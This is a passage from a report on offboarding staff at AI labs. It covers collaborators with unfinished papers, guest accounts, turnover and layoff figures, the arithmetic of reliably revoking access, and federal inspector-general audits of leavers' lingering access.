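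A dishonest person could still sign a certificate that requires them to name their accounts. But if the logs later show an upload to an account they left out, they will find it harder to say that they misunderstood the form.

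## Leavers who keep working with the lab or its collaborators

After Ines hands in her laptop and signs her certificate, she still has to write her half of a paper with two university co-authors. This is normal in research. Reviewers may ask for another experiment months after an author has changed jobs, and sometimes only that author knows how to run it.

Other people leave with longer-lasting ties. Scott Aaronson, a computer science professor, describes in *Openness on OpenAI* the end of a two-year leave he spent at OpenAI as a temporary contractor. In May 2024 he had a few months left and wanted to use them to move watermarking, which marks text as AI-written, closer to release. He planned to keep working on AI safety as an academic and was open to consulting for AI organizations again.

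In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage announced his departure in October 2024 after more than six years. He still hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI and was helping to transfer some of his team's projects to a colleague. OpenAI had offered his next organization funding, API credits and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

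Arrangements like these can be good for everyone. They cause trouble when a lab leaves the old staff account open to make them work.

### People with two employers

A professor who works part-time at a lab can still see the same colleagues every week after leaving it. Facebook (2018) said such dual posts were common across its AI research group. In January 2024, 19 of the 75 tenure-track faculty at the University of Washington's computer science school also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA, according to *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) from UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that work together.

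Universities publish detailed rules for professors who split their time with a company. UT Austin's *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty* lets a professor keep between 20 and 80 percent of a university job and spend the rest at a company, for up to two years at a time. The professor has to disclose the outside work and write a plan for advising students. According to UT Austin's *External Employment Guidelines for Tenured Faculty*, current students and postdocs also sign that plan. Under the same guidelines, HR schedules a reminder to restore the professor's university hours when the appointment ends. The company needs a similar reminder to close the professor's account, because the university may not send one.

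Ownership is easier to settle before someone starts than after they leave. The University of Washington's *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role* warns that company contracts often claim inventions so broadly that they cover university work by accident, and recommends a clause to prevent this. UIDP's *Joint Employment Letter* (2021) is a sample letter on ownership that the researcher and the university both countersign. MIT (2025) goes further and tells staff to keep outside work separate, with different objectives, deliverables and technical scope. A professor who follows that rule should be easy to offboard, because little of their work belongs to both employers.

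Some earlier partnerships avoided the problem by publishing everything. When Facebook AI joined a research program at Berkeley with Amazon, Google and others, it expected all the research to be public and all the code to be open source (Facebook AI, 2019). A researcher who left that program could take almost everything along. Staff at a more secretive lab have more to sort through when a collaborator leaves.

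Students move back and forth even more often. Meta's *Visiting Researcher, AI Mentorship Program (PhD)* employs doctoral students part-time during the academic year and full-time in summer, for one year and sometimes two. Visitors under Google's *Visiting researcher program* typically stay three to 12 months. Both companies know roughly when each person will leave, so they can set an end date on the account when they open it.

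| Who stays connected | What often stays open | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Author of an unfinished paper | Shared draft, private repository, chat channel with co-authors | Decide whether the author may finish it |
| Part-time professor | Joint repositories, datasets at the university, students' access | Check each student's access separately |
| Intern returning to a PhD | Intern account, copies of datasets, university cluster account | Set the end date on the first day |
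| Adviser or contractor | Email, internal chat and files from the old job | Give access only to what the advice requires |
| Former employee with research credits | API keys and credits tied to the staff account | Issue the credits to the new organization |
| Returning employee | Old keys and group memberships | Start with a new hire's permissions |

The lab can't close an account on a university's computing cluster, even if the cluster holds the lab's data. Universities close these accounts at different times. Under Michigan State University's *What Will Happen to the HPCC Account if You Are Not Affiliated*, an account closes when the person's affiliation ends, unless a sponsor renews it. UC Davis' *Separation from the University* lets people log in by SSH for 30 days after the campus closes their main account. A lab should find out when accounts close before it puts a dataset on such a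 cluster, and it should ask the professor in charge for a list of who can read the data. Professors at Stanford University should be able to provide this list, because the university makes them responsible for knowing who works in the research facilities they control.

### Finish, transfer or stop

Ines and her manager should list her outside projects as soon as she gives notice. She will probably forget some, such as the dataset she helped a friend clean last spring, but the lab can fill gaps from its own records. For example, Google's code of conduct lets staff share confidential information outside the company only as needed and under a nondisclosure agreement. A lab with the same rule can search those agreements for Ines's name. It can also check which outsiders have access to her repositories and which drafts she has submitted for publication review.

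For each project, the list should show the draft, code, data, chat channels and computing credits involved, and who owns each one. Then her manager and a publication reviewer choose one of three outcomes:

- **Finish.** Ines completes the work after she leaves. This suits projects that need only public material, or things her co-authors already have permission to use.
- **Transfer.** A named colleague takes over. This suits anything that depends on internal results or systems.
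- **Stop.** Nobody at the lab wants the project, or the lab won't allow it to continue. The manager tells the co-authors within days so that they don't spend months waiting.

The co-authors should get the decision in writing. Otherwise they may learn that Ines has left only when an email to her bounces, and then send the next draft to whatever address they can find for her. If she stays on the project, the lab should open a new chat channel for it, because the old one may contain years of unrelated discussion that any member can read.

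### A new account for a guest

The lab should then close Ines's staff account as completely as if she were never coming back. Many projects can continue without access to lab systems. If a project needs access, she gets a new guest account with a named sponsor, access to that project only, and an end date.

At Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory in California, every guest, or "affiliate," has a host on staff. The first appointment normally lasts up to 12 months, and before it ends, the host gets an automatic prompt to decide whether to extend it. The host also has to collect the guest's badge, laptop and keys. An older version of the rules, Berkeley Lab's *Affiliates* (2022), requires hosts to understand the guest's work well enough to oversee it. Guests can't lead projects, supervise employees or host other guests. They can use a laptop, but an employee must be officially responsible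 for it.

An end date works best if the account closes automatically. NERSC's *Account Policies*, from a US government supercomputing center, let a project's leader set an expiry date for someone's membership, such as a summer intern's. When the date arrives, the center immediately deactivates the account and deletes the password if the person has no other project. People whose projects lapse at the end of the center's year get 60 days to retrieve their data. An AI lab shouldn't copy that grace period, because it would give leavers two months to download the lab's data.

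The sponsor of a guest account may also leave the lab. The two people who recruited Aaronson to OpenAI and were his bosses there both resigned before his own leave ended. A guest account therefore needs a deputy sponsor, and it should close if neither person still works at the lab. The reason for the access can also disappear. At Berkeley Lab, a faculty appointment ends automatically when the professor's campus job does, and a lab could tie a visiting professor's account to the university post in the same way.

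#### Why not convert the old account

It would be easier to keep Ines's account and change its label from "staff" to "guest." Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, does roughly this. Accounts work for a month after the contract ends. Someone who needs longer to finish a thesis or an analysis can register as a guest for 6 or 12 months with a manager's support, and the existing account's expiry date moves automatically. This is reasonable for a physicist finishing a thesis, who doesn't have to copy files or learn a new username.

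Ines's account has accumulated years of group memberships, shared folders and tokens. To convert it safely, IT would have to find and remove everything she no longer needs, whereas with a new account it only has to add the few things she does need. IT would also find out about mistakes sooner with a new account, because Ines will write to her sponsor the same afternoon if she can't open a file, while nobody complains about access she should have lost.

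Converting leavers' old accounts also makes sign-in logs harder to monitor. A daily check for sign-ins by former staff should normally find nothing. If several former employees legitimately use their old accounts, the check will raise an alarm every day, and the people who review the alarms will soon ignore them.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets people link a separate guest account to their old one, according to its *Can I keep my computing account after my contract ends?*. This is better than keeping the old account open, but staff also keep theirs for two months. CERN blocks visiting researchers' accounts once their contracts expire, according to its *Contract termination procedure*. The University of Twente's *Changes in grace period for UT accounts after end of employment* shortened the grace period to one month from March 2025, partly for security, though doctoral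 candidates can extend it by a year.

The change from staff to guest status is a security weak point because the staff account may stay open during it. According to Berkeley Lab's *Account termination policy revisited*, IT will delay closing an account if a supervisor certifies that the person is changing status, for example from employee to guest. The delay typically lasts no more than a few weeks. An AI lab can avoid it by preparing the guest account before the person's last day and activating it when the staff account closes.

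Berkeley Lab also offers to forward email for up to a year if the person used the address for ongoing research. If Ines joined a competitor, forwarding would send her old colleagues' messages to a competitor's employee. An automatic reply with her new address is safer because each sender can decide what to send her.

Returning staff should get new credentials as well. IT should make sure Ines deletes her old GitHub tokens before she rejoins, since adding her back would revive them.

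### Papers, names and released code

AI labs publish very little about what happens to a paper when one of its authors leaves. The sections of Google's code of conduct on outside jobs, advisory roles, inventions and confidentiality contain no rule for unfinished papers. OpenAI reviews its staff's publications under policies that Brundage helped write, but these don't appear to be public. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish any rules on this either. University co-authors should therefore ask the lab, when a project starts, for a written answer about what will happen if an author leaves.

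Information about publication review comes mainly from the press. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An author who has left can't do this, so a joint paper needs someone still at the lab to make the case.

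The lab may have less legal power over a joint paper than its managers assume. In the US, the lab usually owns the copyright in what Ines wrote for her job, but universities commonly let professors keep the rights to their own papers. Co-owners of a joint work can generally publish it without each other's permission. To hold the paper back, the lab has to rely mainly on its confidentiality agreements, so it should review the paper for confidential information and not try to change its conclusions.

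Ines's name should stay on a paper after she leaves if her contribution earned it, because removing it would mislead readers about who did the work. Papers usually list the institution where an author did the research and give the new employer in a note. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose authorship rules are influential outside medicine too, also requires every author to approve the final version. The lab therefore has to show her the finished paper, even if she works for a competitor.

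Once the lab has released code under a standard open-source license, anyone can use it on the license's terms, including Ines and her new employer, although the lab still owns the copyright. She should download the public version and not keep her working copy, which may contain unreleased features or old passwords. The lab should also check whether she can still publish new versions. If the lab's systems automatically install a package she controls, she can put code on its machines even after all her accounts there are closed.

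### Two papers and a job at a competitor

Suppose Ines leaves for a competitor while she has two joint papers under way. In the public-data paper, she and two university co-authors use a public collection of web text to test how the order of training examples affects small models. She is writing the internal paper with a lab colleague and a professor who works at the lab one day a week. It is about why large training runs crash, and it relies on logs from unreleased models.

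Ines can finish the public-data paper. A reviewer reads the draft during her notice period and finds one sentence comparing the results with an unreleased model. The co-authors remove it and continue in a new document, because the old one's version history contains the sentence. The lab then confirms in writing that the three of them can publish without further review as long as they add nothing confidential. Ines wrote the plotting script at work, so the lab either releases it or asks the co-authors to write their own. She doesn't need an account at her old lab because the remaining experiments run on the university's cluster, where a co-author sponsors her account until it expires in June.

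A broad contract with her new employer, a competitor, could also give it a claim to anything she writes about AI, even at weekends. Before signing, she should tell the company about the paper and get a written exception for it. She should not use the company's computing cluster for this work, because that would give it a reason to demand a say in what she publishes.

Ines's colleague takes over the internal paper. She spends part of her notice period writing down how she classified the crashes, then loses access to the draft, the logs and the chat channel. Even a narrow guest account would be a mistake, because each new log would give a competitor's employee confidential information. The account could also draw her new employer into a lawsuit. If the colleague gets stuck, he can't message her for help the way Chang Liu's former teammates at Apple messaged Liu. The professor can keep working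 through his own lab account, but he shouldn't copy the logs to a university cluster where his students could read them.

When the paper is ready, the lab completes its publication review before sending Ines the cleared version, which contains only what the lab is willing to make public. She has ten days to approve it, ask for corrections or withdraw her name, and she keeps it confidential until it is published. If the lab imposes a six-month embargo, it applies to her too.

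The lab might also refuse to release the paper at all. Her co-authors could then study crashes in a model with public weights, if they can do so without using what they learned from the logs. That would take longer and might not show the same effects. The loss to the professor, who needs publications, is a good reason to settle these terms before anyone starts writing.

### The cost to open science and safety research

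Critics could fairly object that AI labs already publish too little and that strict exit procedures will make them publish even less. The head of the startup Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's tighter research rules would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's account of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI. Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but he said he left partly because they had become too much for him.

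If a lab stopped every joint project when an author left, safety research might suffer most. Safety researchers move between labs, nonprofits and governments, so much of their joint work would never be published. That would be a loss to every developer, since all of them can use findings about how models fail. A lab could also suppress an embarrassing paper without banning it, by never naming anyone to take it over.

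Most of this harm is avoidable, because closing a staff account doesn't have to end a collaboration. Ines can finish her public-data paper without lab access, and a guest account can be enough for many projects that need it. Labs can also support research by people who have left. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers outside researchers subsidized API credits, and OpenAI told Brundage that it would support his research without reviewing it before publication.

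Credits only partly solve the problem, because they let an outsider test a finished model but not read its training logs, and the company decides who gets them. The critics are right about internal results, where a lab can delay a paper indefinitely and cite security. To avoid this, a lab should answer within 30 days, identify the passages it considers confidential, and let the authors appeal to someone outside the team that the paper would embarrass. If the lab misses the deadline for a paper based on public data, the paper should count as approved. If the lab blocks a paper about a danger in its own models, a named senior person should sign the refusal and give the co-authors the reasons in writing.

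## High turnover, mass departures and what audits find

A careful manager and administrator could handle Ines's departure correctly, from the service account key to the unfinished papers. But a lab has to do this for everyone who leaves, often several people in the same week and occasionally hundreds in one morning.

### How many people leave AI labs

Most public figures on turnover at AI labs come from companies that count career profiles. The venture capital firm SignalFire tracks more than 650 million professionals this way. SignalFire (2025) put Anthropic's retention at 80 percent, and Fortune (2025) reports the firm's figures for Google DeepMind (78 percent) and OpenAI (67 percent). All three figures cover people hired over the previous two years. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11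 to one.

Turning these retention figures into annual rates takes some guesswork. If 67 percent of OpenAI's hires were still there after two full years, it was losing about 18 percent of them a year. If the figure covers everyone hired over those two years, including people who had just joined, the average hire had been there for only about a year, and the annual loss was closer to a third. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, at about 9 percent, but doesn't update the retention figures for individual labs.

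*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from August 2026. They come from Zeki Data, a UK firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies.

| Lab | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 in 2025 |
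| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | Not given | 3 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in spring 2023 |

The two columns together give a rough departure rate. Suppose OpenAI starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and ends it with 197. It hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, a net gain of 4.7, so about 21 people must have left. The same calculation gives seven for Anthropic. These are only estimates, because the growth rates may be averages over several years. Zeki also leaves out managers, interns and nontechnical staff, who have accounts too.

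Fast growth makes offboarding harder even where few people leave, because new managers may never have handled a departure. If Anthropic's research staff grew by 152 percent in a year, at least 60 percent of the staff at the end of that year had joined during it.

### When many people leave at once

In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 of the people who label data for its chatbot Grok, Business Insider reported. xAI told them by email on a Friday night that their system access would end that day, though it would pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. The next month Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Meta put some of them on a "non-working notice period" until November 21 and removed their internal access, according to CNBC.

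Both companies ended access at the right time, but neither has published how thoroughly it did so. Closing accounts at xAI also wouldn't have removed the tracking software that some of its tutors may have had on their personal computers.

US employers announced 573,195 job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, 39 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. SignalFire lists Meta, Cisco, Block and LinkedIn among the companies with recent layoffs.

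A layoff exposes a weak offboarding procedure because staff have less time to make up for its gaps. Valence Security points out that administrators have to hurry, that HR often tells IT too little, and that individual teams run tools the security staff can't see. The company also has to keep the names secret until the day of the layoff, so IT can't ask managers beforehand what each departing person is running, and some of those managers may be laid off too. A lab can prepare by keeping records of everyone's access all year and by rehearsing the removal of access on test accounts.

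Teams that resign together cause different problems. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found the startup Discovery Loop. Two months earlier John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, had left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. According to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, an informal count of publicly reported moves, lists six researchers who left the startup Thinking Machines Lab, four of them for OpenAI.

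When several people leave a team at once, they may include both the close colleague who would be the obvious choice to take over a researcher's work and the only other person who knows a shared password. When a second member of a team gives notice, the lab should find someone outside the team to take the handover. It should also rotate all the team's credentials, not only those of the people who have resigned so far.

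The lab should also review the group's logs together. If one person copied a folder for all four, individual reviews of the other three would find nothing. Friends have ordinary reasons to leave together, though, so the lab shouldn't treat a group departure as evidence of theft.

### What 99 percent reliability leaves open

A lab with 3,000 staff and 25 percent annual turnover, a rate between the two readings of SignalFire's figure for OpenAI, would lose 750 people a year, or about 14 a week. At that rate, it would take about 28 weeks to process 400 departures, the number of people who have moved from Apple to OpenAI. A layoff of 300 people would bring 21 weeks of departures in one day.

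If 750 people leave a lab in a year and each has 60 access grants (accounts, group memberships, keys and tokens that somebody has to remove individually), the lab has 45,000 grants to remove. If it removes 99 percent of them correctly, it misses 450.

The chance that one person keeps no access is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. About 45 percent, or 340 people a year, therefore keep some access. At 99.9 percent reliability, that share falls to about 6 percent, or 44 people a year. To get it below 1 percent, the lab would have to make no more than one mistake in about 6,000 removals.

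Reducing the number of grants is probably easier than removing them that reliably. If the lab puts most applications behind single sign-on, so that a leaver has 10 separate grants instead of 60, removing each grant with 99 percent reliability leaves fewer than 10 percent of leavers with any access.

A second check helps just as much. If it catches nine in ten of the missed removals, 99 percent reliability becomes 99.9 percent.

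All of this assumes that mistakes are independent, so that missing one of Ines's accounts doesn't make the lab more likely to miss another. In practice, many failures have a shared cause, so very different situations can have the same average.

| What goes wrong | Average reliability | Removals missed in a year | People who keep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff miss one removal in 100 at random | 99% | 450 | About 340, mostly with one grant each |
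| HR fails to report one leaver in 100 | 99% | About 450 | 7 or 8, each with all 60 grants |
| One application ignores every instruction to close an account | 98.3% | 750 | All 750, with one grant each |

Of these failures, HR not reporting a departure affects the fewest people but is probably the most dangerous, because the person keeps all the access they had at work. A single forgotten permission might only let someone read an old wiki. A second check that relies on HR's list of departures will also miss the person, because their name isn't on it.

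The faulty application is the easiest to detect. Testing a single leaver's account there would reveal it, as with the Weights & Biases fault.

### What auditors found in federal agencies

The best measurements come from US inspectors general, independent watchdogs attached to federal agencies, who can demand an agency's records and compare them. The inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security has audited access controls at five of the department's agencies. Three of those audits include figures on the accounts of people who had left: the audit of Citizenship and Immigration Services, in a 2022 report summarized by HSToday; of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), in Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023); and of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), in Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have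 System Access, OIG Finds* (2026).

| Agency | Leavers checked | Counted as late if access continued | Late | Longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | 297 | More than 24 hours after departure | 98 (33%) | 48 people for at least 22 days |
| ICE | 190 | After the last day | 159 (84%) | 25 people for at least 45 days |
| CBP employees | 365 | More than 3 days after departure | 72 (20%) | Not given |
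| CBP contractors | 8,013 | More than 3 days after departure | 1,208 (15%) | Not given |

The agencies set different deadlines, so the falling percentages don't mean that the department improved. ICE might have looked much better under a three-day rule. The latest of the five audits found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also didn't consistently disable departing staff's accounts, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*. The auditors blamed staff shortages, lack of time and inadequate policies.

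CBP had already automated the step most likely to be slow, disabling the account. Software does this on the effective date of a departure once a supervisor or contracting officer has recorded it. But for 623 of the 1,208 late contractors, nobody recorded the departure until more than 30 days after it happened, which is the HR failure from the table above on a much larger scale.

CBP's fallback was to disable accounts that nobody had used for a while. This can catch a forgotten account, but it misses the most serious case, a leaver who still signs in, because each sign-in keeps the account active.

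CBP had a similar problem with people who changed jobs internally. The software removed their old access only on the transfer date, to avoid deleting permissions they needed for the new job. If the paperwork was late, the old access stayed, as it did for 615 of 3,697 transfers. AI labs often move researchers between teams, and someone who changes teams twice before leaving could still have permissions from three jobs.

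The auditors also found that all of CBP's roughly 76,000 network users could reach a highly privileged service account and take over accounts that held sensitive information (Jamison, 2026, *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*). Even a clerk's forgotten login could therefore have been very dangerous.

#### The 2025 departures from the IRS

CBP's figures come from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, when departures were fairly routine. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) better shows what happens when many people leave at once. *Status of the IRS’s Workforce as of January 2026* (2026), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), records that from January 2025 on, 31,273 employees resigned or took an incentive to leave.

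Nearly 21,500 IRS employees accepted a deferred resignation, under which they stopped working but stayed on the payroll for months. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that in June 2025 about 17,000 of them could still get into the IRS network, and more than 14,000 could open at least one sensitive system. None had a business reason for this access. At first, the IRS also had no policy for collecting or disabling their identity cards. *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, also reports that the IRS failed to remove access consistently.

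This was effectively garden leave, and a lab that uses garden leave could easily repeat the mistake. A procedure that starts when employment ends won't cover a researcher who is at home but still on salary. The lab needs a separate trigger, such as a "last working day" field in the HR system, and IT should act on that date instead of the last day of pay.

The same gap appeared in the program that lets IRS staff work on their own phones. Of the 52 participants who left between February and July 2025, 23 were still enrolled after leaving, all of whom had taken deferred resignation, according to MeriTalk. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) told the IRS about them on October 1, and the IRS removed them the next day.

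The IRS did better with equipment. About 22,000 people who left between April and July 2025 had more than 32,000 devices. The IRS had recovered all but 1,308 by November and all but 594, a little under 2 percent, by April 2026. *IRS still looking for hundreds of IT assets assigned to former employees* (Bracken, 2026) lists laptops, smartphones and portable printers among them.

The missing devices were worth about $460 on average, but the IRS had not wiped them, and they could hold taxpayers' records. The IRS had set no deadline for returning equipment and no consequence for keeping it. Some managers had collected laptops but never given them to IT, so some of the losses had little to do with departing staff.

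If the hypothetical lab issued one laptop to each of its 750 leavers and lost the same share, it would be missing about 14 a year, few enough for someone to follow up on each one.

#### Closed tickets and missing lists

The records that agencies use to track departures can be wrong too. The Federal Trade Commission inspector general's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined 20 departures from fiscal year 2024. Twelve of the people leaving had door keys, and in 10 of those cases staff marked the key as returned before receiving it. They did the same with identity cards in nine of the 20 cases.

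A facilities team had closed the tasks early because it used the same system to count current employees, and open tasks made the count wrong. It tracked the actual returns in a separate log. The auditors found no security incident as a result, and the team has stopped closing tasks early. But an executive looking at the main system would have seen tasks marked complete before the keys had been returned.

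All 20 cases were also still open, each with at least one unfinished task, because nobody was in charge of closing them. The laptop return records didn't show what the agency had originally issued. Five of 13 accounts with Westlaw, a legal research service, and one of three with PACER, the federal courts' document service, ended eight to 59 days late. The auditors chose the 20 cases by judgment, not at random, so the percentages don't describe the whole agency.

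Contractors' equipment can go unaccounted for when neither the contractor nor the client makes sure it is returned. Auditors examined 30 contracts that the State Department ended in 2025. On seven, the contractors had government laptops and phones. The contracting officer closed four of those seven without checking that the devices had come back, so the department doesn't know whether they did. The officer told auditors that returning equipment was the contractor's job, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Nobody Asked the Contractors to Return the Laptops* (2026).

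### What former employees report

Surveys of people who have left jobs give much higher figures. Two from November 2026 came from companies that sell IT management or security services and so have an interest in the result. In Augmentt's survey, 44 percent of 1,007 people could still get into company systems after leaving a job in the past three years (Tilo, 2026, *Former workers' lingering workplace access leaves employers at risk*). In Sagiss's survey, 79 percent said that at least one account or access point still worked after their last day (Tilo, 2026, *Offboarding gaps leave laid-off workers with system access*).

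Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. An "access point" could include a door code or an app still signed in on a phone. Both surveys also rely on people's memory and on their having tried to sign in, since a leaver who never tried can't know whether it would have worked.

In Augmentt's survey, 13 percent of those who kept access after leaving said their login still worked on the day they answered, or about 6 percent of everyone surveyed. Sixteen percent of those with access could open a company AI assistant. Almost two-thirds had never told their former employer, so a lab shouldn't wait for leavers to report the problem.

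Sagiss found that 78 percent of people who resigned had leftover access, the same rate as among people who were laid off or fired. Employers have more reason to be careful when they dismiss someone, so this suggests that most leftover access comes from forgotten accounts rather than a decision to trust the person leaving. Returning equipment made no apparent difference either, since 82 percent of those who returned a laptop or other device still had a working account. A third said it was unclear who was responsible for closing their access or that nobody seemed to be handling it.

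Nearly half of Sagiss's respondents admitted using a former employer's systems after leaving. The most common reason was curiosity about what still worked. Ten percent did it to help a former colleague or finish a handover. OpenAI says Chang Liu did much the same with his old team at Apple.

### How far these figures apply to AI labs

AI labs don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether they do better than federal agencies. Labs have newer systems, more money, and engineers who can automate tedious work. But they also adopt new tools quickly, let researchers create their own keys, and grow so fast that last year's list of systems is out of date. This is only a guess, but I think a leading lab closes main accounts faster than CBP and has more forgotten keys.

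The causes these audits found should apply to AI developers better than the percentages do. When a manager reports a departure late, the account stays active too long, whether it gives access to a border database or a training cluster. A lab that depends on thousands of contractors also has the same difficulty as the audited organizations in learning that one of them has left.

The audits also measure delays in offboarding rather than any resulting harm. The IRS gave its auditors evidence that the people with missing devices had not used its network after leaving, and the FTC's auditors found no incidents. Most late account closures at an AI lab would probably be harmless too, but one that let a former staff member keep access to model weights might not be.

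### Checking that offboarding is complete

The easiest check is to compare lists. Someone exports the accounts from each system, matches them against HR's list of current staff, and investigates every account without a current owner. TIGTA found that 279 of the 91,661 people authorized to use sensitive IRS systems as of July 2023 no longer worked there. They made up only 0.3 percent of the total, but a comparison would identify them by name, and one person could work through the list in a few days.

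Comparing accounts with a staff list doesn't work if the list is wrong. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in April 2023, but about 10 percent of them should have been marked as gone. A comparison would not have flagged their accounts. In nearly 300 other cases, investigators couldn't determine what access a former contractor had because the IRS couldn't find the person's identification number.

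The lab therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on HR's list, such as payroll, vendors' invoices or contract end dates. If a vendor stopped billing for someone in March and that person's account is still open in May, the lab should call the vendor. The same comparison works for equipment if staff carry it out. At the National Archives, staff were supposed to match departures against equipment records every month but weren't doing so, according to NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026).

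Besides testing real leavers' old credentials, a lab could create a fictitious employee every month, give them a typical researcher's access, and put them through the normal exit process without warning IT. A tester would then try every credential. If an application fails to close the account when instructed, the tester will find the fault at no risk to anyone.

The measured time to revocation depends on when counting starts. If CBP had counted from when a supervisor created the record, its automated system would have looked fast even for contractors who had left a month earlier. The lab should count from the hour it intended access to end until the last credential stops working.

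Averages also hide the accounts that stayed open too long. Suppose 14 people leave in a week, and the lab closes 13 of their accounts within 10 minutes and the last one after 30 days. The median is 10 minutes or less, which looks excellent, and the mean is a little over two days, although no account took about that long to close. The lab should report the slowest case and explain it.

Closed cases are worth sampling because tasks can be closed early, as they were at the FTC. A reviewer who didn't handle the original departure picks some cases at random, asks for proof of each step, and tries the credentials again. The sample has to be fairly large to be informative. If the reviewer checks 30 cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 clean cases, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

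Our hypothetical lab could check 100 leavers a year, plus every leaver who had access to weights. It should also check some people who changed teams and some who are on garden leave.

Agencies then have to fix the problems that audits find. The US Agency for International Development had not carried out four of eight earlier recommendations about leavers' accounts and records, according to USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program*. After its audit, the TSA began reviewing access controls every month and writing a formal process for removing leavers' access sooner.

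### Whether outside auditors will look at offboarding

The White House said on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's parent SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and until they appear it isn't clear whether auditors will have to look at departing staff. "Internal controls" could easily include access removal, but it could also mean only tests of the models.

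State laws address offboarding indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, but it doesn't prescribe an exit procedure. It also requires developers to report serious incidents. Unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a departing employee who copied weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports.

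Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. If they test a developer against its own framework, they will cover offboarding only as far as the framework does. Anthropic's ten published controls for model weights don't mention departing staff, so an auditor could confirm all ten without examining any departures.

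Existing commercial audits may go further. Many business customers ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 audit, in which accountants commonly pick a sample of people who left and check when the company closed their accounts. But the company decides which systems the audit covers, and it may include the product it sells and leave out the cluster where it trains models. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results.

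A lab could publish the essential numbers without helping an attacker. This example is invented:

> Between July and September, 188 people left, including 31 contractors. We closed 181 main accounts within 15 minutes of the planned time and the other seven within two days. The slowest closure was for a contractor whose vendor told us late. An outside examiner tested 40 closed cases and found one API key that still worked. We have disabled it and checked who used it.

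This paragraph doesn't name any system or reveal how the lab detects copying. The first lab to publish one like it would look worse than competitors that publish nothing. That is a good reason to put the requirement in the January standards, where it would apply to all six companies at once.
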